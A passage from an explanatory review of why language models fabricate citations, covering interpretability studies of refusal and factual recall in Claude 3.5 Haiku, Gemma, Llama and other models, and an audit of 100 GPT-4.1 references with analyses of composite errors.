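For Batson, the default holds. The chat features and two features for unknown names activate the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features identified in the Jordan graph is active. (Batson has of course written papers, including this one, and the model did allow that he might be a researcher.)

The researchers then activated the "known answer" features. At 5 times their normal level, the model still gave no title but stated that Batson had written several papers and worked in computer science. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", supposedly a work on ethical decisions in business. Changing the activity of one group of features can therefore turn a refusal into an invented work.

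For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features are active without any intervention, though less than for Jordan. They inhibit both "unknown name" and "can't answer". When the researchers pushed the "known answer" group down to −5×, the other two groups rose to 32% and 63% of their reference levels. At −10×, they reached 57% and 80%, and the model declined to name a paper without more context. It still described Karpathy as the author of many influential papers, so the intervention had not erased what the model had stored about him.

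Lindsey and colleagues conclude that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the model's refusal to answer, even though the model lacked the information to name one of his papers. Recognising a name is often a fair guide to whether the model can answer a question about it, but not in this case. Once the model was answering, a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess at what a deep-learning researcher had written.

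The first half of that explanation has better support than the second. In a longer answer printed with the experiment, the model first lists Karpathy as a coauthor of the ImageNet paper, then attributes the paper mainly to Krizhevsky and Hinton. It then gives "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did write. So the model had at least one correct title stored in its parameters but produced the wrong one first. The circuit helps to explain why the model answered at all, but not how it selected a title.

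It is also unclear how much recognition the model needs before it answers. On the Batkin question, which the model refused, the "known answer" group was at 28% of its level for Jordan. On the Karpathy question, which it answered, none of the three groups was above 16%. If both figures use the same scale, the level of the "known answer" group can't explain why the model answered one question and refused the other. Features for Karpathy himself may inhibit the refusal directly, as those for Jordan do.

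Attention could also be involved, as it is in Gemma 2 2B, where the "unknown" feature reduces attention to the name. If a similar effect occurs in Haiku, an attribution graph would not show it.

The account rests on four questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only one of them wrongly without intervention. This shows that recognising an author can contribute to a false attribution, but not how many fabricated references start this way.

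### Attempts to find the circuit in other models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights. By August, several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings in small models, according to a report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic and four other organisations. For example, Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. The report's examples do not include the default refusal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph shows what happened on one prompt, not a general procedure, and that error nodes often hide the important steps.

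The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* tests the Batkin and Jordan sentences on the base version of that model. The author found no default refusal, as expected for a model without chat training. The author then took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and boosted them on the Batkin sentence. At twice their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. At 5 times, it fell to 1.6%. This is weak support for the Haiku circuit, because the boosted features probably include facts about Jordan and not just a signal that the name is familiar. Switching them off on the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did switching off the same number of random features.

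Che and Li's experiments are a better test, because they use chat models and natural values. If models refuse by default and recognizing a name turns refusal off, making an unknown name look known should remove many refusals. The results for the broader familiarity direction they tested in Gemma 2 2B fit this prediction. Making unknown names look known removed most of the gap in refusals, while making known names look unknown reproduced only 27% of it.

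Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. Making a known name look unknown reproduced 89% of the gap, while the reverse change eliminated only 7%. So an ordinary signal of unfamiliarity is nearly enough to make Llama refuse, whereas Haiku kept answering the Jordan question under far stronger steering. Che and Li changed only one layer at one token, so later parts of Llama may have compensated. Still, the result suggests that models don't all connect familiarity to refusal in the same way.

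Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, approached the question from the other end, by looking for whatever decides between answering and declining. They studied ten chat models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and measured a margin just before the first word of the reply:

Δ = *z*(best answering token) − *z*(best declining token)

Here *z* is the score the model gives a token. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The team then found that a median of 5.2% of the attention heads and feed-forward parts affect the margin.

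In these models, the parts that favour answering act in earlier layers than the parts that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the outcome. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the questions that the models should have declined. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying the declining parts even a thousandfold hardly reduced unwarranted answers. These models therefore appear to answer by default, with a late correction, whereas Haiku refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also describes attempting an answer as the default in three small models.

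The two accounts do not directly conflict, however. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definitive answer or that come without the passage needed to answer them, so familiar names did not cause the difficulty. Haiku also had a pathway that favoured naming a sport, but refusal outweighed it. Differences in chat training could explain whether a model usually answers or refuses.

The kind of fact requested may matter as well as the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compares 15 relations, such as that between a person and their birthplace. Some are nearly linear, meaning that one fixed linear calculation turns the model's hidden state for the subject into something close to the answer. Models invented answers about unknown subjects more often when the relation was more linear. The study does not show why, but such a calculation would produce a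 plausible answer for any name, even one the model does not know.

Errors like the Karpathy one may also be harder to train away than guesses about unfamiliar people. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers based on the model's associations with the subject from those that are not. After training on 1,000 examples of the second kind, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those where its associations misled it. Training on the misleading associations themselves raised that figure only to 33%. The hidden states in these cases depend heavily on the subject, so learning to refuse for one familiar name does little to help the model refuse for another.

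## How a model gets from an author's name to a title

When someone asks a model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy on image recognition, the model has to choose a title unless it refuses to answer. Anthropic's graphs help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a similar question, but not why it named the ImageNet paper. The best available account of that choice comes from work on simpler facts, such as which city a building is in. On this account, a model combines the pieces of a name, adds information it associates with the name, and then extracts the requested item.

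The experiments behind these steps used buildings, companies, athletes and other subjects that suit short questions. None of them examined how a model gets from an author to a title, so applying their findings to references is an inference.

### What a model adds to a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found where the information first appears, using a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. Then they ran the same prompts with random noise added to the vectors for the name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its original value. The effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

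effect = p(answer, with noise and one state restored) − p(answer, with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 10%, and restoring one state brings it back to 50%, that state has an effect of 40 points. (These numbers are invented.)

Across 1,000 real facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of this recovery, restoring up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the Space Needle as soon as the name is complete, and that attention later copies those facts to the position where the answer starts.

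Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied what GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J retrieve about a subject. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). At each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name into scores for the whole vocabulary, then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off the early feed-forward layers at the name's last token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

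Only one of these associations is the answer. To find out how the model selects it, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state what is being asked, lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the question first and then use it to extract an item from the name. In 68.2% of GPT-2's cases, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the final answer first. In the hidden state of the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy the strongest association.

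Word order matters because the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the text before it. In "a paper by Andrej Karpathy on image recognition", the hidden state at "Karpathy" can't depend on the topic. The early layers would have to make information about his papers in general available, and later attention would have to select the one on image recognition. Both steps are presumably harder for references than for an athlete's sport, because an athlete usually has one sport but a researcher may have a hundred papers.

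### How names become lookups

Names also share parts. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball, but a model shouldn't infer that a Michael Duncan does. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) examines how Pythia 2.8B avoids this problem, using 1,500 athletes from three sports. The first two attention layers gather the name's tokens at its last token. Five feed-forward layers then turn the combination into a hidden state from which a linear probe can read the sport. A large part of the state for "Michael Jordan" could not be predicted from other Michaels and other Jordans, so the model treats the full name at least partly as a unit.

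The team tried to work out how those five layers perform the lookup, but largely failed. They suspect there isn't much to find, since nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball and the model has to memorise the pair. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were mostly different from those that mattered for another. If the same is true of authors and their titles, a model may have stored one of an author's papers well and another hardly at all.

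Newer work suggests that the roles of the two parts of a layer differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces four models, including two diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In all four, the main early site is the feed-forward layers at the last token of the name, as in earlier work. Qwen and a diffusion model derived from it also show a smaller contribution from early attention.

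The two results may be partly compatible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar early attention effect in GPT-J and interpreted it as the model recognising a name that spans several tokens. If Qwen does the same, some of the attention effect comes from combining the name's tokens rather than from recalling facts. Either way, the finding that retrieval happens at the end of the name has held up well, but the claim that feed-forward layers do nearly all of it now looks too general.

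These locations also may not be where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing a single feed-forward layer in GPT-2, which changed the model's answers as intended. But Geva and colleagues point out that later researchers could change a fact by editing layers that tracing had not picked out.

### How a famous paper can win

Extraction is less selective than the account so far suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined Pythia 2.8B on a small, handwritten set of facts that it could recall. The score *z* of each possible next token is roughly the sum of what every attention head and feed-forward layer adds to it:

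z(token) ≈ Σ contribution of each component

This let them calculate how much each component contributed to the right answer. For attention heads, they could also tell which words in the prompt the contribution came from.

Some attention heads use information almost entirely from the subject, whatever the question is. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads use information almost entirely from the relation (here, "is from the country of") and promote many countries, whoever the subject is. A third group combines the two. The feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. The model usually gives the correct answer because that answer receives support from both the subject and the relation.

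A model might handle a request for a paper in a similar way, with the author as the subject and the topic as the relation. The table shows how this could work for a paper by Karpathy on image recognition. The titles are real, but the scores are invented, and the table includes only three possible first words for the title.

| First word | Paper | From the author | From the topic | Total | Probability |
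|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Karpathy's paper on describing images | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 69% |
| ImageNet | The famous paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15% |
| Visualizing | A paper by Karpathy on networks that process text | 4 | 0 | 4 | 15% |

The topic raises the likelihood of the ImageNet paper more than that of Karpathy's paper, because far more texts mention the ImageNet paper in connection with image recognition. Karpathy's paper is still the most likely overall, since it is the only one that both the author's name and the topic make more likely.

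If the model had seen few texts that connect Karpathy to his papers, the contribution from the author might be half as large. The totals would then be 3.5, 4 and 2, and the probabilities 35%, 57% and 8%. The model would probably name the ImageNet paper, even though nothing connects it to Karpathy. Because the contributions are added, strong support from the topic can make up for having none from the author.

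This example is simplified. The name of an author who works on image recognition would probably raise the ImageNet paper's score too, which makes the error more likely. In larger models, Chughtai and colleagues found early signs that the heads that attend to the relation also depend on the subject, which may make the error less likely. The scores also apply to tokens rather than whole titles, and many titles start with "Deep", so the model can get the first word right and still name the wrong paper.

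Weak attention to the author's name would have the same effect as halving the author's contribution. Gemma's "unknown" feature reduces attention to a name, which could be one way for the topic to outweigh the name when the author is unfamiliar.

### Too little information, or the wrong choice

Recall can therefore fail early, if the model adds too little to the name, or late, if it has the right item but extracts another. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, estimated how often each happens. They gave three models questions with a single right answer, such as the capital of a country. When a model got one wrong, they looked at what its feed-forward layers had produced at the last token of the subject. They counted the error as late if the right answer was among the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one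 layer, and as early otherwise.

| Model | Wrong answers | Early failure | Late failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The top 1% is a loose threshold. In Llama 2 it includes 320 tokens, and a well-known city or country might rank that high for reasons that have little to do with the subject. The share of late failures could therefore be too high.

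But a second test supports the distinction. Yu and colleagues looked for random noise that made a model prefer the right answer, then checked which components accounted for the improvement. These were mainly lower feed-forward layers at the subject for early failures, and upper attention layers just before the answer for late failures.

In late failures, the subject was also more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17, measured by comparing the words' input vectors). The same was true of early failures, but both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). The paper describes models as less certain in early failures, but in its table entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is slightly lower for early failures than for late ones (4.54 against 4.76).

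The Karpathy error looks like a late failure, because Haiku produced one of Karpathy's real titles later in the same answer. For an author with three rarely cited papers, an early failure seems more likely. Both are guesses. Yu and colleagues left out relations with several right answers, which would exclude the relation between authors and their papers. They also scored only the first token of each answer.

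Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, give an example of a famous name displacing an obscure one. Their prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model gives Elon Musk a much higher probability. To see how this happened, they took the hidden state where the answer starts and converted it at each layer into the words most compatible with it. They also replaced words in the prompt to test which ones supported which candidates. By the last layer, phrases such as "technology entrepreneur" and "founded multiple tech companies" supported Musk.

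They explain the error as the model drifting towards whatever often appeared with such descriptions in its training data. Something similar could happen when a model has written a title and must supply an author, which would fit the audit's finding that recognisable names in fabricated references tend to belong to prolific researchers. But the Ganor case is only one example, and most of the paper tests models of about a billion parameters or fewer on ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river.

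The paper's strongest correlation, r = −0.86, is between errors and a score for how well the final hidden state fits the context. This result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model computes its next token from that state, which almost guarantees a close relationship.

### Keeping the parts of a record together

A reference can be wrong even when every part of it is real. To avoid the composite that credits *DeepFM* to Kingma and Ba, the model would have needed to keep each author with that author's own title, which cognitive scientists call binding. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how models bind items that are in the prompt.

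Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short prompts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to connect him to Thailand and not to France. They found that it adds a kind of tag to the hidden states of items that belong together:

state at "Bob" = content(Bob) + name tag 2

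state at "Thailand" = content(Thailand) + country tag 2

Alice and France get the first pair of tags. The tags don't depend on the particular person or country, so the researchers could estimate them by averaging over many prompts and then swap them. When they swapped only the tags on the countries in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell from about 99% to between 0% and 3%, because the model now connected Alice to Thailand. When they also swapped the tags on the names, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

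That mechanism is enough for two or three pairs, but not for longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied hidden states between prompts designed so that each possible way of finding the answer would lead to a different word.

Position in the list was a reliable guide at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated by finding the group that contains the word in the question and by following a direct pointer to the answer. A simulation combining all three methods matched the models' predicted probabilities with 95% agreement.

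If someone pastes a reading list into a prompt, a model can presumably use the same methods to keep authors and titles together, with more risk of mixing up neighbours in the middle of a long list. (Neither study tried this with references.)

When the model recalls a reference from memory, it has no such list to use. Feng and Steinhardt note that tags like these must be in the hidden states, because the model creates them as it reads, whereas recalled facts come from the weights. Nobody appears to have shown that a model's weights contain anything comparable for references, such as a marker that two authors, a title, a venue and a year belong to one paper.

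When a model can't look up a reference, it has to rely on how strongly each part suggests the others. This often works. Kingma, Ba, the conference and 2015 all point to "Adam", and the paper is so widely cited that the whole reference appears many times in training text. But Kingma also published "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" with Max Welling at the same conference one year earlier, so only the coauthor and the year distinguish the two papers. For less famous papers, the coauthor and year may have very little influence on which title the model produces. The model could then give a title that has some connection to each detail separately, even though no real paper matches them all.

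This would explain composites well, but so would simpler causes. For example, the model might sample one unlucky token and then complete another famous title. The real composites in GPT-4.1's references give some evidence on when similar papers get mixed up, but not on whether a missing tag causes this.

### From a title back to its author

A person who knows that Kingma and Ba wrote the Adam paper can usually name them when asked who wrote it. A language model may not be able to, because models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A", a limitation known as the reversal curse.

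The way models recall facts suggests why. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a model recalls B by building up information at the last token of A, after which an attention head extracts B. Training on "A is B" strengthens this path, but not one that starts at B. Current models also generally use different vectors for reading a word and writing it, so producing a name of several tokens is a different task from recognising it. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they studied how models recall facts and did not train any models on reversed facts.

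We can also see this as a binding problem. If a model stored each paper as a record whose fields shared a common tag, it could retrieve any field from any other. With only one-way associations, it can retrieve a field only from those that came before it in the training text.

The order of fields in a reference therefore matters. Most reference lists give the authors before the title, which trains a model to produce the title from the authors' names. A paper's first page usually puts the title first, as do many catalogue entries. Famous papers appear so often in both orders that a model probably learns to produce either field from the other. A rarely cited paper may appear only a handful of times, mostly in one order.

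The two directions also differ in difficulty. A title usually has one correct list of authors, but to find it the model has to recognise a string of ten or more tokens, many of them common in other titles. An author's name is shorter and more distinctive, but it may lead to dozens of titles.

If the two paths differ in strength, asking a model for the same papers in an authors-first format and in a title-first format should produce different errors, particularly for rare papers. This would be easy to test, but none of the recall studies has done it.

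### Why some questions invite guesses

Names and titles aren't the only things that affect recall, because models find some relations easier to guess than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (January 2026) measures this with 15 relations, such as a company's CEO, a landmark's country and a star's constellation. For each relation, Lu, Liu and colleagues took real pairs of subjects and answers and fitted a linear map from the hidden state *s* of the subject to the hidden state *o* of the answer:

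ô = W*s* + *b*

They fitted W and *b* on three quarters of the pairs and tested the map on the rest. The linearity score is the average improvement in how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

linearity = average of [cos(ô, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the cosine between the subject's state and the answer's is 0.1, and the map raises it to 0.8, the improvement is 0.7. In the paper's examples, a landmark's country scores 0.94 and a company's CEO scores 0.62.

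The team then asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about 200 made-up subjects per relation, such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" The right response was to decline, so they counted any specific answer as an invention. The correlation between linearity and the share of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, and was 0.90 and 0.58 in two larger Mistral models.

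Lu, Liu and colleagues suspect that the map produces the guess by turning "Tedoso Hall" into something close to a country. But linear relations also tend to have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy by any method. The researchers tried to adjust for this and still found the correlation, though they acknowledge they could not fully separate linearity from the number of possible answers. They also did not change the hidden states to test whether the map causes the guesses, and each correlation is based on only 15 relations.

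A second result may be more relevant to references. When the same models gave wrong answers about real subjects, those answers were more often of the right kind, such as an actual country, for more linear relations (r = 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often named things that don't exist. One model, asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, invented a "Salomon Menuhin".

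None of the 15 relations is bibliographic, but going from a paper to its venue is probably similar to going from a star to its constellation, since the options are few and well known. Models should therefore sometimes choose a real but wrong conference. Going from an author to a title is probably much less linear, so the errors should include titles that nobody wrote. Both kinds of error occur among the NeurIPS references.

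The other half of the result fits the biomedical test less well. If the relation between authors and titles is far from linear, models should often decline when they don't know an author's work, yet only two of the 26 models in that test declined with any frequency. This may be because the test asked models to fill a gap in a passage rather than answer a question about a named person. Chat training may also teach models to respond to requests for references even when they can't recall any.

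### Training on new facts

Further training can weaken a model's recall of facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) the biographies of 2,000 of them. Then they trained it to answer questions about people it had learned, except that every question about one attribute, such as the university, was about the 1,000 people it had not been taught about.

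For that attribute, the model's accuracy on people it had already learned fell by more than half compared with a model trained only on familiar facts. Accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. It fell most when every example of an attribute was new. Even a few such examples lowered it considerably, but mixing in familiar examples of the same kind reduced the loss.

After this training, the model attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer. In terms of additive recall, the name would contribute less and the wording of the question more. The way the errors spread fits this idea. In one experiment, performance fell by about 26% on the task that had included new facts and by 17% to 19% on tasks with similar wording, but by only 6% to 7% on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference.

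Attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This reduced errors on the Wikidata questions, although attention to the names in those questions fell even further. The penalty may have helped by preserving other information that the attention layers carry.

Ending the training with familiar facts was a simpler remedy. When these made up the last 20% of the examples, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on familiar facts. Spreading the same examples throughout the training worked less well. The team repeated its main experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but again used short facts about people.

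Developers might fine-tune a model on new papers to teach it recent literature. If references behave like these biographies, that could make the model worse at recalling older papers, especially when the new examples all use the same reference format. Nobody has measured this effect for references. It would matter most for systems that have to cite from memory.

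## What 100 references from GPT-4.1 show about rare and similar papers

If a model recalls a reference through associations between the reference's parts, it should more accurately recall papers that appeared often in its training text. Niimi (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in June 2024, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The model had no search tool and had to fill in a template with authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. It could leave a field blank if unsure, but could not add an explanation.

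Human checkers then looked for each paper in Google Scholar, mainly by title. Fifteen references were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one error, and 17 matched nothing. Even if we treat the 100 references as independent draws, the true share of nonexistent works could be from about 11% to 26%. References on vision transformers and diffusion models were the most accurate, and those on graph transformers and LoRA, a method for fine-tuning with less compute, were the least. But each topic had only five references, so one or two papers can change the ranking.

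### Citations as a stand-in for exposure

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training text, so outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in it. Niimi used each paper's citation count instead. Every citation adds the paper to another reference list, and highly cited papers also appear in blogs, courses and forums.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) checks this assumption by searching two public collections of training text, with 1.4 trillion and 6.1 trillion tokens, for the title and first author of 6,048 papers. Papers with four or fewer citations had average counts near zero, and papers with more than 128 had consistently higher ones. These are group averages, so an individual paper may appear far more or less often than its citations suggest. For GPT-4.1, timing adds another error, because Niimi collected the citation counts 16 months after the model's training text ended.

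Niimi scored each reference 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if nonexistent, and first compared the references above and below the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. However, statistics in Niimi's earlier paper on the same references, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), show that this comparison included the 17 nonexistent works, which have no citations of their own.

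The two averages imply groups of 49 and 51 references. If all 17 nonexistent works were in the less-cited group, the real papers in that group would average 1.09, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16. On the same assumption, 12 of the 49 references to more-cited papers were entirely correct, compared with 3 of the 34 references to real, less-cited papers. Citations still seem to help, but most references to well-cited papers contained an error.

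### The two thresholds

A second analysis covers only real papers, 81 of the 83. Niimi used a small language model to turn each generated reference and its genuine counterpart into vectors, then calculated the cosine between them. This similarity rose with the natural logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75):

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line gives a similarity score of 0.53 at 100 citations, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.94 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20. Citations account for 56% of the variation in scores, and the scores vary less among the most-cited papers. However, the similarity score is lenient. One reference scored 0.80 even though GPT-4.1 had invented its coauthors, venue and page numbers.

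To look for a turning point, Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

The curve reaches one half when the expression inside exp is zero:

ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51

citations = exp(4.51) ≈ 90

Niimi interprets this as the point where the model starts to shift from composing references to recalling them. Because the similarities were rescaled, it is only the midpoint between the worst and best in the sample, and does not mean that half of the references to papers with 90 citations are correct. The curve also rises very gradually, from 10% at between one and two citations to 90% at about 6,000, so it gives little reason to think that anything changes abruptly at 90 citations.

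Niimi chose the second threshold, 1,248 citations, from a graph. Many similarities cluster near 1 once the logarithm reaches about 7, or roughly 1,100 citations. The least-cited paper in that cluster, "Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data", has 1,248. Niimi describes papers above this level as recalled nearly word for word, but also prints four counterexamples:

| Paper | Citations | Similarity | Main errors |
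|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" | 2,613 | 0.829 | Every author, year, journal |
| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | 0.864 | Most authors, year, venue |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks" | 12,218 | 0.816 | Year, venue |
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | 0.914 | Title, year, volume |

In this sample, then, 1,248 citations is where near-perfect recall first appears, not where it becomes reliable.

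### Which fields come first

Niimi checked seven fields separately in each of the 68 partly wrong references. References to more-cited papers had more correct fields (a rank correlation of 0.667). Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate starting from fairly low citation counts. Coauthors and venues were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers.

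Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This is plausible, but the method also favours titles. A reference with a badly wrong title would usually match no paper, so it would be counted among the 17 nonexistent works and excluded from this analysis. An experiment on Qwen2.5-32B also ranks the fields differently.

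The year had almost no correlation with citations (r = 0.038). Niimi suggests that, for all but a few landmark papers, GPT-4.1 estimates when research on the topic was most active and picks a plausible year.

A simpler explanation is the request itself, which asked for recent papers and included a template whose example was dated 2023. GPT-4.1 dated all four papers in the table 2023, although they came out between 2020 and 2022. The template also put the year before the title, so the model had to write the year before naming the paper.

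The analysis also omits the 15 entirely correct references. Their years were right and many were probably to famous papers, so leaving them out could hide a correlation. In the earlier paper, Niimi lists the year among the fields that GPT-4.1 tended to reproduce exactly. So the evidence that models don't learn publication years is weak.

A wrong volume number may follow from a wrong year rather than from a separate failure of memory. The article on generative adversarial networks appeared in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM*, in 2020. GPT-4.1 dated it 2023 and gave volume 66, which is the right volume for 2023. It also gave "Switch transformers" a wrong year and the volume of the NeurIPS proceedings that matches that year, 36. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition for the journal *Polymer* shows that a model can work out such matches, but nobody has traced the calculation in GPT-4.1.

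### Two composites taken apart

Niimi opens with an example from marketing that is not one of the 100 references. RFM analysis ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. When asked for recent papers on it, GPT-4.1 gave a 2010 paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which it attributed to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora.

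Niimi traces two of the surnames to Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote about product design in 2007, although GPT-4.1 gave both the wrong initials. The title matches "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" (2005), by Fader, Hardie and Lee, up to the word "Using", then continues with a more generic phrase. The journal the model named, the *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice*, is real, but both papers appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which may have helped to link them. The other two authors, the volume and the pages have no known source.

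The second composite is the reference to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other to produce realistic data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 and published a new version of the paper in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined the two and added a subtitle that belongs to neither:

| Part of the reference | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Goodfellow and six coauthors | Both papers, without Aaron Courville |
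| "Generative Adversarial Nets" | The 2014 paper |
| "A Review and New Perspectives" | A 2013 survey of representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, Courville and Pascal Vincent |
| *Communications of the ACM* | The 2020 paper |
| 2023, volume 66 | Probably the year in the template, and the volume that fits it |
| Issue 2, pages 84–96 | Unknown |

The subtitle is exactly that of the 2013 paper, and Bengio is also the last author in GPT-4.1's list. Niimi doesn't identify a source for the subtitle, noting only that it sounds like a survey. Niimi counted this reference as partly wrong, although no paper has the title it gives. An audit that searched for exact titles would have counted it as fabricated.

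These sources are inferred from resemblance, and a surname or a stock phrase could have come from many texts. But the general pattern also appears in earlier models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises a study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fabricated ones often paired real authors with invented titles.

### Similar papers as overlapping memories

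Niimi attributes the Goodfellow reference to interference between similar memories and compares this to interference in a Hopfield network, an older kind of neural network that stores patterns. Given part of a pattern, the network adjusts its state step by step until it settles on a stored one. If two stored patterns are very similar, it may settle on a blend that matches neither.

The comparison has some mathematical basis, because attention in a transformer has the same form as retrieval in a modern version of this network. Leaving out some scaling, one step is:

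new state = Σᵢ *pᵢ* × patternᵢ

Softmax converts scores for how closely the current state matches each pattern into the weights *p*. If the scores for two patterns were 8 and 2, the first would get 99.8% of the weight and be retrieved almost unchanged. If they were 5.0 and 4.9, the weights would be 52% and 48%, and the result would be a mixture. The 2014 and 2020 papers have the same authors and nearly the same title, so a request for one would match the other almost equally well.

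Niimi calls this an analogy, not proof of a mechanism, since the study had no access to GPT-4.1's hidden states. The equation also doesn't apply directly, because attention works on the current text and neither Goodfellow paper was in the prompt. Ordinary token-by-token prediction could produce the same reference. Once the model had written a colon after "Generative Adversarial Nets", it could have continued with a familiar subtitle from the same field.

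If the interference account is right, papers with near-identical neighbours should get mixed up more often than other papers with the same citation count. We could test this, but one example isn't enough to show whether it's true.

### How far the results extend

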